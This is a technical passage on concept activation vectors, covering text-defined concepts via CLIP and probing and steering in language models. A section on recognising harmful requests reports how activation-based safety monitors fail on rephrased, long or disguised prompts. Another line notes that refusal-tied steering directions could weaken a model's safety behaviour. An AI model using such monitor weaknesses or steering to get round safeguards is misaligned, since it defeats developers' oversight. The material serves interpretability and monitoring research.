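A CAV needs example images, and collecting them is often the slowest part of a TCAV analysis. For example, testing whether a chest X-ray classifier responds to pacemaker wires requires X-rays with and without wires, and finding them may take a radiologist's time. CAVs trained on only a few images are also unreliable. *LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) trained ordinary CAVs for 468 visual concepts, each from 10 images with the concept and 10 without. These CAVs averaged only 65 to 73% accuracy on held-out images, depending on the network.

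Since 2023, some methods have let users define a concept with a text description, such as "striped", instead of a set of example images. These methods rely on a second model that has already been trained to match images with text. Testing a new concept then takes almost no extra work, but errors in the second model can affect the explanation of the model being tested.

### One space for pictures and captions

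The second model is usually CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and both kinds of embedding have the same number of entries. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs and adjusts both networks to raise the cosine similarity of each true pair and lower that of the mismatched ones. If $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ that of its caption, half of the loss is

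$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ plays the same role as in the contrastive loss of He and colleagues. The other half compares each caption with all the images. After training, anyone can classify a photograph by checking whether its embedding is closer to "a photo of a zebra" or "a photo of a horse". Used this way, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without any of that network's 1.28 million training images.

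The loss depends only on how much closer a caption is to its image than other captions are. If every caption embedding shifted by the same amount, in a direction along which the image embeddings don't vary, all the similarities would change equally and the loss would stay the same. Image and caption embeddings can therefore stay apart. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, with centres 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. They called this the modality gap.

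### Translating activations into CLIP's space

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, connected CLIP's text embeddings to image networks that had never been near a caption. They ran the same images through both models and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from the other network's activations $a_i$ to CLIP's image embeddings $z_i$:

$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert Wa_i+b-z_i\rVert^2.$$

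Fitting the map requires images but no labels. The map was fitted on ImageNet's training images, and a random fifth of them was roughly enough. The same map then works for every phrase. The analyst puts the phrase into several templates, such as "a photo of the large {}", averages the embeddings, and compares the average $t$ with the translated activation of any image.

They tested ResNets and vision transformers trained only on ImageNet, some of them without labels. Vision transformers trained without labels sorted images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. In a test of a ResNet-50 on 28 labelled attributes, a random image with an attribute was more similar to the phrase for that attribute about 80% of the time than a random image without it. Body parts and other components worked best, and colours worked worst.

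Moayeri and colleagues didn't compute TCAV scores, but a CAV follows in one step. If we measure similarity by the dot product $t\cdot(Wa+b)$, its gradient with respect to the activation is

$$v=W^\top t.$$

This is a filter CAV, with the usual risk of tilting, because $W$ contains the weights that best predict CLIP's embedding.

### Translating phrases into activations

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, go the other way. They fit a linear map $H$ from CLIP's space to the target network's activations, along with a reverse map $G$. For images, where both models supply an answer, they minimise

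$$\lVert H(z)-a\rVert^2+\lVert G(a)-z\rVert^2.$$

A phrase has no true activation in an image network, so they add a cycle loss, which penalises any embedding that changes on a round trip:

$$\lVert H(G(a))-a\rVert+\lVert G(H(z))-z\rVert+\lVert G(H(t))-t\rVert.$$

The CAV is $v=H(t)$, and its dot product with the gradient gives the usual sensitivity. Moayeri and colleagues had found that translating from CLIP's embeddings to a network's activations was less effective than the reverse, possibly because CLIP's embeddings have fewer dimensions than most networks' activations.

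The main tests used ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and others on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with written reports. For the X-rays, the embeddings came from a medical model related to CLIP. All the tests used the last layer before the output, where a TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, so Nicolson and colleagues ranked phrases by sensitivity instead.

To plant a shortcut, they removed every training patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from the reports, both for the network trained on this reduced data and for one trained on the full data. Of the top 50 sentences for atelectasis, 44 concerned support devices in the first network, compared with 13 in the second. The share about atelectasis was 4% in the first and 56% in the second. The network trained on the reduced data also detected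 atelectasis much better in test images with the same bias than in ordinary ones, which independently suggests that it used the devices.

This is good evidence that the method can detect a strong shortcut. But Nicolson and colleagues didn't compare their CAVs with image-based ones, so their experiments don't show how much accuracy the analyst loses by not collecting images.

### Copying CLIP's ratings

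Huang and colleagues skip the general map and fit each CAV separately. CLIP rates how well the phrase matches each of 1,000 unlabelled images, and training looks for a direction $v$ whose cosine similarity with the target network's activations reproduces those ratings:

$$\min_v\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\cos(v,a_i)-\tilde s_i\bigr)^2,\qquad \tilde s_i=\frac{s_i-\mu_{\text{CLIP}}}{\sigma_{\text{CLIP}}}\,\sigma_{\text{target}}+\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

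Here $s_i$ is CLIP's rating, and the second formula rescales the ratings to the mean and standard deviation typical of similarities in the target network. If CLIP's ratings average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the target's similarities average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a rating of 0.26 becomes 0.80. The full method also averages several templates and gives more weight to images that resemble all the labelled concept images to a similar degree.

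The comparison with image-based CAVs covered nine ImageNet networks. These are the accuracies on held-out images for four of them:

| CAV | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 labelled images | 68.9% | 71.3% | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| Text-to-Concept | 70.0% | 72.4% | 70.2% | 67.2% |
| LG-CAV without rescaling | 67.2% | 67.5% | 67.9% | 63.2% |
| LG-CAV with rescaling | 74.9% | 74.2% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
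| Full LG-CAV | 77.5% | 76.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

LG-CAV also trained on the 20 labelled images in this test, so the table shows that text can supplement a small concept set, but not that it can replace one. Huang and colleagues checked the version without labels by comparing its top 100 images for a phrase with CLIP's top 50. The 100 images included 73 to 86% of CLIP's 50, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This measures agreement with CLIP, which could be wrong about the concept.

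They also reported TCAV scores for pairs of concepts and classes with similar names. The scores were 76 to 90% for ordinary CAVs and 94 to 99% for CAVs defined by text. But in every pair the concept was expected to raise the class's logit, so this test, like the necktie test, can't detect a CAV that raises the logit of every class. The rescaling could make such CAVs more likely. If the target's activations all point roughly the same way, $\mu_{\text{target}}$ is well above zero, and the CAV for any phrase gains a component along the average activation.

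*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts LG-CAV to models that take images and text and answer in words. It uses ridge regression to predict CLIP's ratings from the activations, without labelled images. Apart from details such as the penalty, this gives the same direction as $W^\top t$, because least squares fits each number in CLIP's image embedding separately and the rating is a weighted sum of those numbers. The method can test 20,000 English words in a minute or two on one graphics card.

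### From the word "striped" to a score

Suppose each CLIP embedding had only three numbers. The first two vary across pictures and phrases. The third is 0.8 for every phrase and a different fixed value for every picture, which is an idealised modality gap. The phrase "a photo of something with striped texture" has the embedding $t=(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$, and the average over many unrelated phrases is $m=(0.1,\,0.2,\,0.8)$.

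The analyst fits a map from CLIP's space to the two-number layer from the earlier examples and gets

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-2.5\\1&-0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Since the third number never varies between pictures, the fit contains no information about what a change in it should do to the activation. The last column of $H$ is useless for comparing a phrase with a picture. Subtracting the average phrase first removes its influence:

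$$v=H(t-m)=H\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-0.2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the zebra logit $a_1a_2+a_1$, four zebra photographs give these sensitivities:

| Activation | Gradient | Average phrase subtracted | Phrase mapped directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 3) | 3.4 | −1.0 |
| (5, 3) | (4, 5) | 6.2 | −2.2 |
| (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 3.0 | −2.2 |
| (−2, −3) | (−2, −2) | −2.8 | 1.2 |

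The TCAV score is 0.75. Without the subtraction, the CAV is $Ht=(-0.8,\,0.2)$, all four directional derivatives change sign, and the score is 0.25. A significance test would need CAVs from unrelated phrases to find the chance level, since there is no random image set to redraw.

The gap adds the same error, $Hm$, to every phrase's CAV. This shifts each phrase's sensitivity by the same amount, so the ranking of phrases does not change as long as the CAVs keep their original lengths. The TextCAVs formula does not subtract the gap, but the paper reports rankings. The shift can change a TCAV score, because that score depends on the sign of the sensitivity.

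### When the phrase misses the concept

Small changes in a caption's wording can change how CLIP classifies an image. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) includes a picture that CLIP classifies as a dog with one caption template and as a frog with another that means the same. Changing the template can reduce the accuracy of models like CLIP by more than 6%.

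Descriptions that rely on negation or word order can fail altogether. Moayeri and colleagues noticed that CLIP's text network often ignores negation, so "not striped" may give much the same direction as "striped". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that CLIP largely treats a caption as an unordered collection of words when matching it with an image. A phrase like "a striped horse on plain grass" is therefore risky, because CLIP may also match it with a plain horse on striped grass. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) traces this to training, where the words, regardless of order, are often enough to pick out the right caption.

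Even an ordinary word may be the wrong one for a concept. When Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned models on drawings of striped and solid rectangles, the words they expected to work were not significant, so they used the top-ranked words, "bars" and "cube", instead. They had to do the same for hollow and filled shapes. Choosing words this way makes their validation look a little better than an analyst could expect, because someone auditing an unfamiliar model can't use the right answer to choose the word.

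Before involving the target network, researchers can quickly check the phrase by sorting a few hundred images by their CLIP similarity to it. If the top images for "striped" aren't striped, the CAV won't represent stripes either. Repeating the analysis with several synonyms and prompt templates shows how much the score depends on the wording.

### What the map loses

In many of the model pairs that Moayeri and colleagues tested, the linear map explained more than 60% of the variation in the second model's embeddings. Because that figure is an average, the map can still lose a concept completely. For example, fine texture might account for 1% of the variation and fall entirely within the unexplained part.

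TextCAVs is also limited by its linear map $H$, which takes 512 numbers as input and so can only reach a 512-dimensional subspace of a layer with 2,048 dimensions. If the network's response to stripes lies partly outside that subspace, no phrase can produce the right direction. The cycle loss doesn't prevent this, because it can be low even when $H$ maps a phrase to the wrong direction, as long as $G$ maps it back.

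Subtracting averages partly corrects the modality gap. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) do this for both images and phrases in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. The correction is complete only if the gap is the same for every pair of image and phrase. Chowers and colleagues prove that training tends towards a constant gap under certain conditions, but in real models the gap is only approximately constant.

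Other studies report mixed results from closing the gap. Chowers and colleagues found that it made predictions more robust to small disturbances but had inconsistent effects on accuracy, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites experiments where it made performance worse. These studies match pictures with captions, where adding a constant to every caption's similarity doesn't change which caption ranks highest. The same constant can flip the sign of a sensitivity, so the studies provide little evidence about that sign.

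Newer methods change what the map must preserve. *CE-FAM* (2025) uses several layers of the target network and adds a loss that makes the mapped features' similarities to each phrase match CLIP's. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains a nonlinear map without CLIP so that the class names reproduce the target network's class probabilities. This ties the map more closely to the target network but may discard concepts that don't help separate the classes. When Moayeri and colleagues trained a linear map to classify ImageNet pictures, it did about 5% better on related tasks and 11% worse on unrelated ones.

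### Concepts the network doesn't represent

A text-based method produces a direction for every phrase, even if the target network doesn't represent the concept. Most of the ImageNet networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested recognised digits barely better than chance, probably because digits hardly matter for ImageNet. The phrase "the digit seven" would still produce a CAV and a TCAV score for these networks. With image-based CAVs, an analyst could notice the problem from low accuracy on held-out examples, but a text-based method has no labelled examples to check.

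It is also hard to tell from the score alone which step failed. Janizek and colleagues compared their sensitivities with the measured effect of each feature on the model's answers, across eight pairs of features. The correlation was above 0.6 for six pairs but was not significantly positive for the other two, left versus right and top versus bottom. CLIP may represent position poorly, the regression may have lost that information, or the layer may not encode it linearly.

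Twenty or thirty labelled images can help show why a text-based CAV fails. If CLIP's similarity to "left" doesn't distinguish left from right, the phrase is the problem. If it does, and a linear classifier trained directly on the target network's activations succeeds where the text-based CAV fails, the map is the problem. If that classifier fails too, the network probably doesn't represent the concept linearly at that layer. Checking a few important phrases is usually enough, so the analyst needs far fewer images than for training a CAV for every concept.

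### CLIP's associations and the network's

The most serious risk is that the explanation describes CLIP rather than the target network. Suppose CLIP places "savanna" close to "zebra" because the two words often appear in the same captions. The map then sends "savanna" to a direction near the target network's zebra activations, and the phrase gets a high sensitivity for zebras even if the target network doesn't use the background. Nicolson and colleagues list the top phrases for several ImageNet classes, such as "green frog" and "boreal toad" for bullfrogs. These phrases are sensible, but CLIP would associate them with bullfrogs regardless of what the target network has learned.

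Comparing two target networks under the same CLIP is more informative. In the atelectasis experiment, both networks were tested with the same medical CLIP, so its associations alone can't explain the rise from 13 device sentences to 44. The rise must have come from the networks or from the maps fitted to them.

Janizek and colleagues ran a more direct test. They fine-tuned models on simple drawings in which one feature always appeared with the label "positive" and another usually appeared with "negative". In the images used for the explanation, the second feature usually appeared with "positive" instead. Correlating CLIP's ratings with the model's answers gave the second feature the expected negative sign in only 18% of 60 tests, while sensitivities along the text-based CAVs did so in 92%, so the gradients evidently added information about the model. However, the expected sign was based on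 the training data, and some models may not have used the second feature, since the first was enough to predict the label.

The word that defines a text-based CAV can also mislabel a real dependency, so reporting the word alone can mislead. For a model that predicted whether skin lesions were malignant, "tattoo" and "purpura" (purple spots from bleeding under the skin) were among the words that most raised the probability of "malignant". The images that aligned most strongly with these CAVs showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. When Janizek and colleagues drew purple dots on generated pictures of skin, the probability of "malignant" rose in the settings that the CAVs had predicted.

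Removing the direction instead of changing the picture would not have shown that the name was wrong, for the same reason as in Visual-TCAV's removal test. The method of Canizales and colleagues has the same limit. It searches for the smallest sets of phrases whose removal from the activations changes a prediction.

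## Concept directions in language models

Most of the networks discussed so far take images as input, even where the user described the concept in words. TCAV needs only activations, gradients and examples, so it also works on text. With text, the analyst has to decide which activations to use and what counts as the output. Much of the recent work on language models uses concept directions to detect a concept or change what the model writes, rather than to compute a TCAV score.

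### Activations for every token

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes one activation per token. A 32-layer model therefore computes 1,600 activations for a 50-token prompt. In most models that generate text, a token's activation can reflect only that token and the ones before it. Analysts often use the last token's activation because it can reflect the whole prompt. They can also average the activations over all tokens, or take the maximum across tokens of each number in the activation.

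The concept set consists of texts, such as prompts on one topic or pairs that differ only in the concept ("The hotel was lovely" and "The hotel was dreadful"). As with a relative CAV, what the two texts in a pair share cancels out.

Kim and colleagues' definition of sensitivity is not specific to images, so TCAV can be applied unchanged to a sentiment classifier with one logit for "positive" and one for "negative". To test whether complaints about waiting times count towards "negative", an analyst could collect 30 reviews that mention waiting and 30 that don't, fit a CAV at a middle layer, and count the negative reviews for which a small step along the CAV raises the "negative" logit. If the step moves every token's activation, the sensitivity is the sum of the slopes at the individual tokens.

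*Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) applies TCAV to a toxicity classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, with sentiment as the concept. Its CAVs are averages of concept examples, without the average of a comparison set subtracted, so they include whatever all texts have in common. Suppose the concept examples average (10.5, 1), all texts average (10, 0), and the gradient is (−0.1, 1). Before scaling, the sensitivity is −0.05 along the concept average and 0.95 along the difference between the two averages. Abraham and colleagues did use a comparison set in their test on restaurant reviews.

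### What takes the place of the class logit

A text generator has a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks a yes-or-no question, the analyst can use the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No". For open-ended text, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that express a concept. For "geographic locations", these might include "Paris" and "river". Let $V_c$ be this set of tokens, $p_j$ the probability of token $j$, and $s_j$ the slope of its logit along the CAV. The total probability of the set then has the slope

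$$\sum_{j\in V_c}p_j\,(s_j-\bar s),\qquad \bar s=\sum_j p_js_j.$$

This is the earlier formula for the slope of a class probability, summed over several tokens. For a TCAV-style question, the tokens can express one concept and the CAV another. For example, tokens that express an apology and a CAV for "formal" can be used to test whether "formal" makes apologies more likely. Shafran and Geva used the same concept for the tokens and the CAV.

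Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, "great", "good", "bad" and "the", with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The first two express praise, and the slopes of the four logits are 2, 1, −1 and 0. The probability-weighted average slope is 0.1, so the probability of praise has a slope of 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.37. In another context, the probabilities might be 0.001, 0.002, 0.4 and 0.597. With the same logit slopes, the slope for praise is only about 0.005, because praise is unlikely in that context.

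Shafran and Geva split the slope into three factors:

$$\sigma_p(s)\times\sigma_p(r)\times\operatorname{corr}_p(r,s).$$

Here $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest, and the standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its probability. They call the factors capacity (how much the step changes the output), responsiveness (how easily the concept's probability can move in this context) and alignment (whether the step favours the concept's tokens). In the first context above, the factors are 0.94, 0.46 and 0.86, and their product is 0.37.

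They tested the factors on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with 50 concepts and 16,000 passages of web text. For each concept, they added its difference-of-means direction and measured the rise in the concept's probability. Low capacity cut the rise by 84%, and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. When alignment was low, adding the direction could make the concept less likely.

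Standard deviations can't be negative, so the sign of the slope depends only on alignment. A TCAV score over many prompts would be the share with positive alignment, so it would leave out the two factors that made the effect large or small.

Shafran and Geva cover a whole reply by adding up the slopes at each later token, which amounts to holding the words of the reply fixed. For most concepts, the effect levelled off within nine tokens.

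### Reading, sensitivity and steering

An analyst can do three things with a direction $v$ at an activation $a$:

- Reading takes the dot product $a\cdot v$ to estimate how strongly the concept is present.
- Sensitivity is the slope of the output along $v$, as in TCAV.
- Steering replaces $a$ with $a+\varepsilon v$ and lets the model continue from there.

A direction can be excellent for reading a concept from a model's activations but poor for steering the model's output. Suppose a model is about to start an email with either "Dear" or "Hey", and a layer outputs two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Their averages are (1, 3) for formal prompts and (−1, −3) for informal ones. Within each set, they vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 respectively. The logit of "Dear" minus that of "Hey" is $2a_1$, so changing $a_2$ has no effect on the output, even though $a_2$ clearly separates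 formal from informal prompts.

Language-model researchers usually call a linear classifier trained on activations a linear probe. The best one here has weights (0.5, 6), almost all on the second number. For an informal prompt at (−1, −3), the chance of "Dear" is 12%, and a step of length 4 has these effects:

| Direction (length 1) | Prompts classified correctly | Sensitivity | Chance of "Dear" after the step |
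|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (0.08, 1.00) | 99.9% | 0.17 | 21% |
| Difference of means (0.32, 0.95) | 99.7% | 0.63 | 63% |
| First number only (1, 0) | 69% | 2.00 | over 99% |

The best direction for reading a concept is the worst for steering it, and vice versa. Real models seem to have a milder form of this problem. Shafran and Geva found that in any one context, the output mainly responds to the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions out of thousands, depending on the model. Difference-of-means directions had 26% more capacity than linear probes.

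They then trained "causal probes", linear probes with weights restricted to the 128 directions that affect the output most. Steering scores rose by a median of 17% on Llama and 118% on Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. In these models, therefore, most of the information needed to detect a concept is also available in directions that affect the output.

### Detecting hallucinations and topics

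In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) combine information from all layers. At each layer they train a nonlinear predictor of a concept and extract the directions along which its output changes most. They project a text's activations onto these directions and train a final classifier on the projections from every layer. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough.

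With Llama-3.1-8B, their detectors recognised hallucinated answers in the HaluEval benchmark with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o when prompted to judge the same answers. Logistic regression at the best single layer reached 92.8%, so their more complex method gained only one percentage point on this task. The gain was larger when they reused directions from question answering to detect hallucinations in general. Logistic regression at one layer then reached 71.0%, and the best combination of layers reached 84.6%.

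*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in sentences from company reports and news, using four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Linear probes, which are simpler classifiers, were more accurate in every comparison than concept vectors from the type of predictor that Beaglehole and colleagues used. The probes were also more accurate than the models' own yes-or-no answers. On social topics, for example, a probe on Gemma-4-31B was 91.5% accurate, compared with 80.4% for the model's answers.

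For governance, a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.6% accuracy, while the best probe reached 86.3%. A probe's high accuracy on activations therefore doesn't show that it relies on more than vocabulary.

### Recognising harmful requests

The same problem affects safety monitoring, where developers want to detect harmful requests from activations the model already computes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained SVMs on the last token's activation in Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the training collections but much lower on requests from other collections. For one Llama-3.1-8B classifier, it fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on one new collection of harmful requests and 41.7% on another.

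The researchers tested what the classifiers had learned by rewriting harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, such as "How to make a bread". The classifiers correctly labelled only 8 to 37% of these as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased some of the harmless versions, the figure rose to 83 to 100%, so the classifiers had relied heavily on phrasing. Certain words also misled the classifiers, which flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts like "How to kill a Python process".

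The collapse in accuracy may look worse than it is. On a collection that contains only harmful requests, accuracy is the share of requests that score above a fixed threshold. If all scores shift downwards on new data, accuracy can approach zero even if harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, fitted difference-of-means directions on five Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, using a standard collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. He then tested the directions on 70 pairs, each containing a harmful and a legitimate request about the same topic. Ranking, measured by AUROC (the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one), fell from at least 0.996 on the broad data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. The original thresholds still caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests,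 but they also blocked 69 to 99% of the legitimate ones.

The directions apparently represented "dangerous topic" more than "harmful request", as one would expect, because the harmful requests were compared with ordinary instructions, which differ from them in both respects. Schwarz trained on labelled pairs instead, which is the text version of using a relative CAV, and could read the distinction in all three models he tried. This result suggests that the examples were a bigger problem than the activations.

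Changing the prompt can also improve probes slightly. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, append a short instruction to classify the request and read the activation at the end of the instruction. They tested probes on 13 collections, always leaving the test collection out of training. The instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the AUROC was already high. Asking the model to sort requests into "A" and "B", without explaining either label, worked about as well as using "malicious" and "benign". Most of the gain therefore seems to come from asking for a classification, whatever the categories are called.

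Probes can also fail on prompts much longer than those they were trained on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of these requests in short prompts but 99.1% in very long ones, because the many low-scoring tokens outweigh the few high-scoring ones. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 99,980 score −1, the mean is −0.9988, almost the same as for a harmless prompt whose tokens all score −1.

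Taking a maximum over tokens avoids the dilution, but a long harmless prompt has many tokens that could score high by accident. One version of the linear probe that used a maximum missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a nonlinear probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised, so it is better as a filter than as the only defence. Sending the least certain 8% of prompts to a language model for a second check gave fewer errors than either method alone. These findings informed the probes that Google has deployed for Gemini.

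### Choosing how hard to steer

If the steering strength is too small, the output doesn't change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates a separate strength for each prompt. It takes the CAV from a logistic regression with weights $w$ and offset $b$.

Because the CAV $v$ has length 1, adding $\varepsilon v$ raises the classifier's score $w\cdot a+b$ by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. To reach a target probability $p_0$, the score has to equal $s_0=\ln\bigl(p_0/(1-p_0)\bigr)$, which gives

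$$\varepsilon=\frac{s_0-b-w\cdot a}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A positive $\varepsilon$ adds the concept and a negative one removes it. If the probability is already on the right side of the target, the method does not change the activation. With several concepts, a numerical optimiser searches for the smallest total strength that meets all the targets. The same arithmetic works for any concept, so someone could misuse directions tied to refusal to weaken a model's safety behaviour.

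The target is the classifier's probability, not the model's. In the email example, the classifier has weights (0.5, 6) and no offset, so its score at (−1, −3) is −18.5. A 90% probability of "formal" corresponds to a score of 2.2, so the required strength is (2.2 + 18.5)/6.02 = 3.4. This step raises the classifier's probability of "formal" to 90%, but it raises the model's probability of "Dear" only from 12% to 19%.

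The method nevertheless worked fairly well on toxicity. Zhang and colleagues built CAVs from about 100 pairs of prompts that asked for text with and without the concept. In a second version, they kept only prompts whose replies turned out as intended. The table shows the average toxicity of the continuations, rated from 0 to 1 by an automatic tool:

| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat, most toxic prompts | Llama-2-7b-chat, random prompts | Llama-2-7b, most toxic prompts |
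|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.181 | 0.096 | 0.415 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 0.191 | 0.101 | 0.445 |
| Steering with a fixed strength | 0.162 | 0.085 | 0.403 |
| CAV from all prompts | 0.123 | 0.067 | 0.349 |
| CAV from checked replies | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.396 |

The gain was much smaller on Llama-2-7b, which has no chat training. On the chat model's most toxic prompts, the CAV from checked replies also made the text less predictable to a larger Llama model, a rough sign of lower quality.

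The sentiment task was to continue 1,000 negative film reviews in a positive tone. On the chat model, the best CAV succeeded 55.7% of the time, compared with 52.8% for an instruction. On the plain model, it succeeded 48.3% of the time, slightly below the 49.6% of a method that combines token probabilities.

The evidence on topics consists mostly of examples. When Zhang and colleagues steered towards "sports" and asked about a building, the model described a stadium. Steering towards "film" inserted that word into sentences where it made no sense. In a test that combined three concepts, raising the strength of "sports" made the text more about sports, while formality and sentiment stayed fairly stable.

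A steered model may also react to the steering itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models can sometimes detect and name a concept vector added to their activations. Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought in about 11% of trials at a moderate steering strength, and never when no vector was added. For some concepts and strengths, a changed reply might therefore be partly a reaction to the steering.

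### Comparison with prompting and sparse autoencoders

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts, using 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Detection was measured by AUROC. For steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it showed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

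Their comparison included sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers then label the directions, usually with the help of a language model. These are average results over the four layers:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
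| One direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high for steering, the same ranking as in the email example. ReFT-r1 did better still because its training also rewards raising the probability of replies that show the concept. Prompting beat every direction, and its lead was larger on the 9B model. In the toxicity results, by contrast, an instruction made things slightly worse, perhaps because asking a model to leave something out is harder than asking it to include something.

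A classifier that counted words reached 0.914 on detection, which makes the other detection scores less impressive. Sparse autoencoders were at a disadvantage because the automatic labels for their directions were often shallow. When Wu and colleagues used the training data to pick a better autoencoder direction, the detection score rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell to 0.157.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports much better results for sparse autoencoders when labelled data is used both to select directions and to label them. The autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark. This largely overturns their poor ranking, though LoRA was itself well behind prompting in AxBench.

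### Conceptors

Adding one vector shifts every activation by the same amount. A conceptor is a matrix that filters the activation instead, keeping the directions in which the concept's examples have large values and shrinking the rest. Let $R$ be the average of $aa^\top$ over the examples, and let $\alpha$ (the aperture) control how much the filter lets through. Then

$$C=R\,(R+\alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}.$$

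The filter multiplies an activation's component along each principal axis of $R$ by a gain of $r/(r+\alpha^{-2})$, where $r$ is the average squared value along that axis. With $\alpha=1$ and average squared values of 9, 1 and 0.01 on three axes, the gains are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.01, so the filter turns an activation of (2, 2, 2) into (1.8, 1.0, 0.02).

Conceptors can be combined like logical statements:

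- NOT is $I-C$, which changes these gains to 0.10, 0.50 and 0.99.
- AND is $(C_A^{-1}+C_B^{-1}-I)^{-1}$, which keeps what both filters keep. Gains of 0.90 and 0.50 on the same axis combine to 0.47.
- OR keeps what either filter keeps, and follows from the other two as NOT (NOT A AND NOT B).

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression on two Gemma-2 models and Qwen-2.5-3B. They used 100 pairs per concept and pooled both poles, such as positive and negative sentences, into one filter. At layers where a concept occupied several directions, conceptors matched or beat additive steering and produced degenerate text in 13% of cases, compared with 58% for additive steering. One likely reason is that a conceptor with gains below 1 can't lengthen an activation, whereas adding a large vector can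 push it far outside its usual range.

The average gain also helped to choose a layer without labels. On most test sets, it correlated strongly with how well a probe could detect the concept at that layer, but not on one depression dataset, where probes barely beat chance at any layer. AND was informative only for related concepts, such as views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights, which shared enough directions. Sentiment and political leaning shared too few.

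Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that a conceptor can achieve any effect that additive steering can, because its main directions contain most of the difference of means. That seems too strong, because a conceptor only rescales the components an activation already has. With a gain of 0.9, a component of 2 becomes 1.8, −2 becomes −1.8, and 0 stays 0. Adding a vector can turn a neutral activation into a positive one, but a conceptor fitted to both poles of a concept scales positive and negative components by the same factor.

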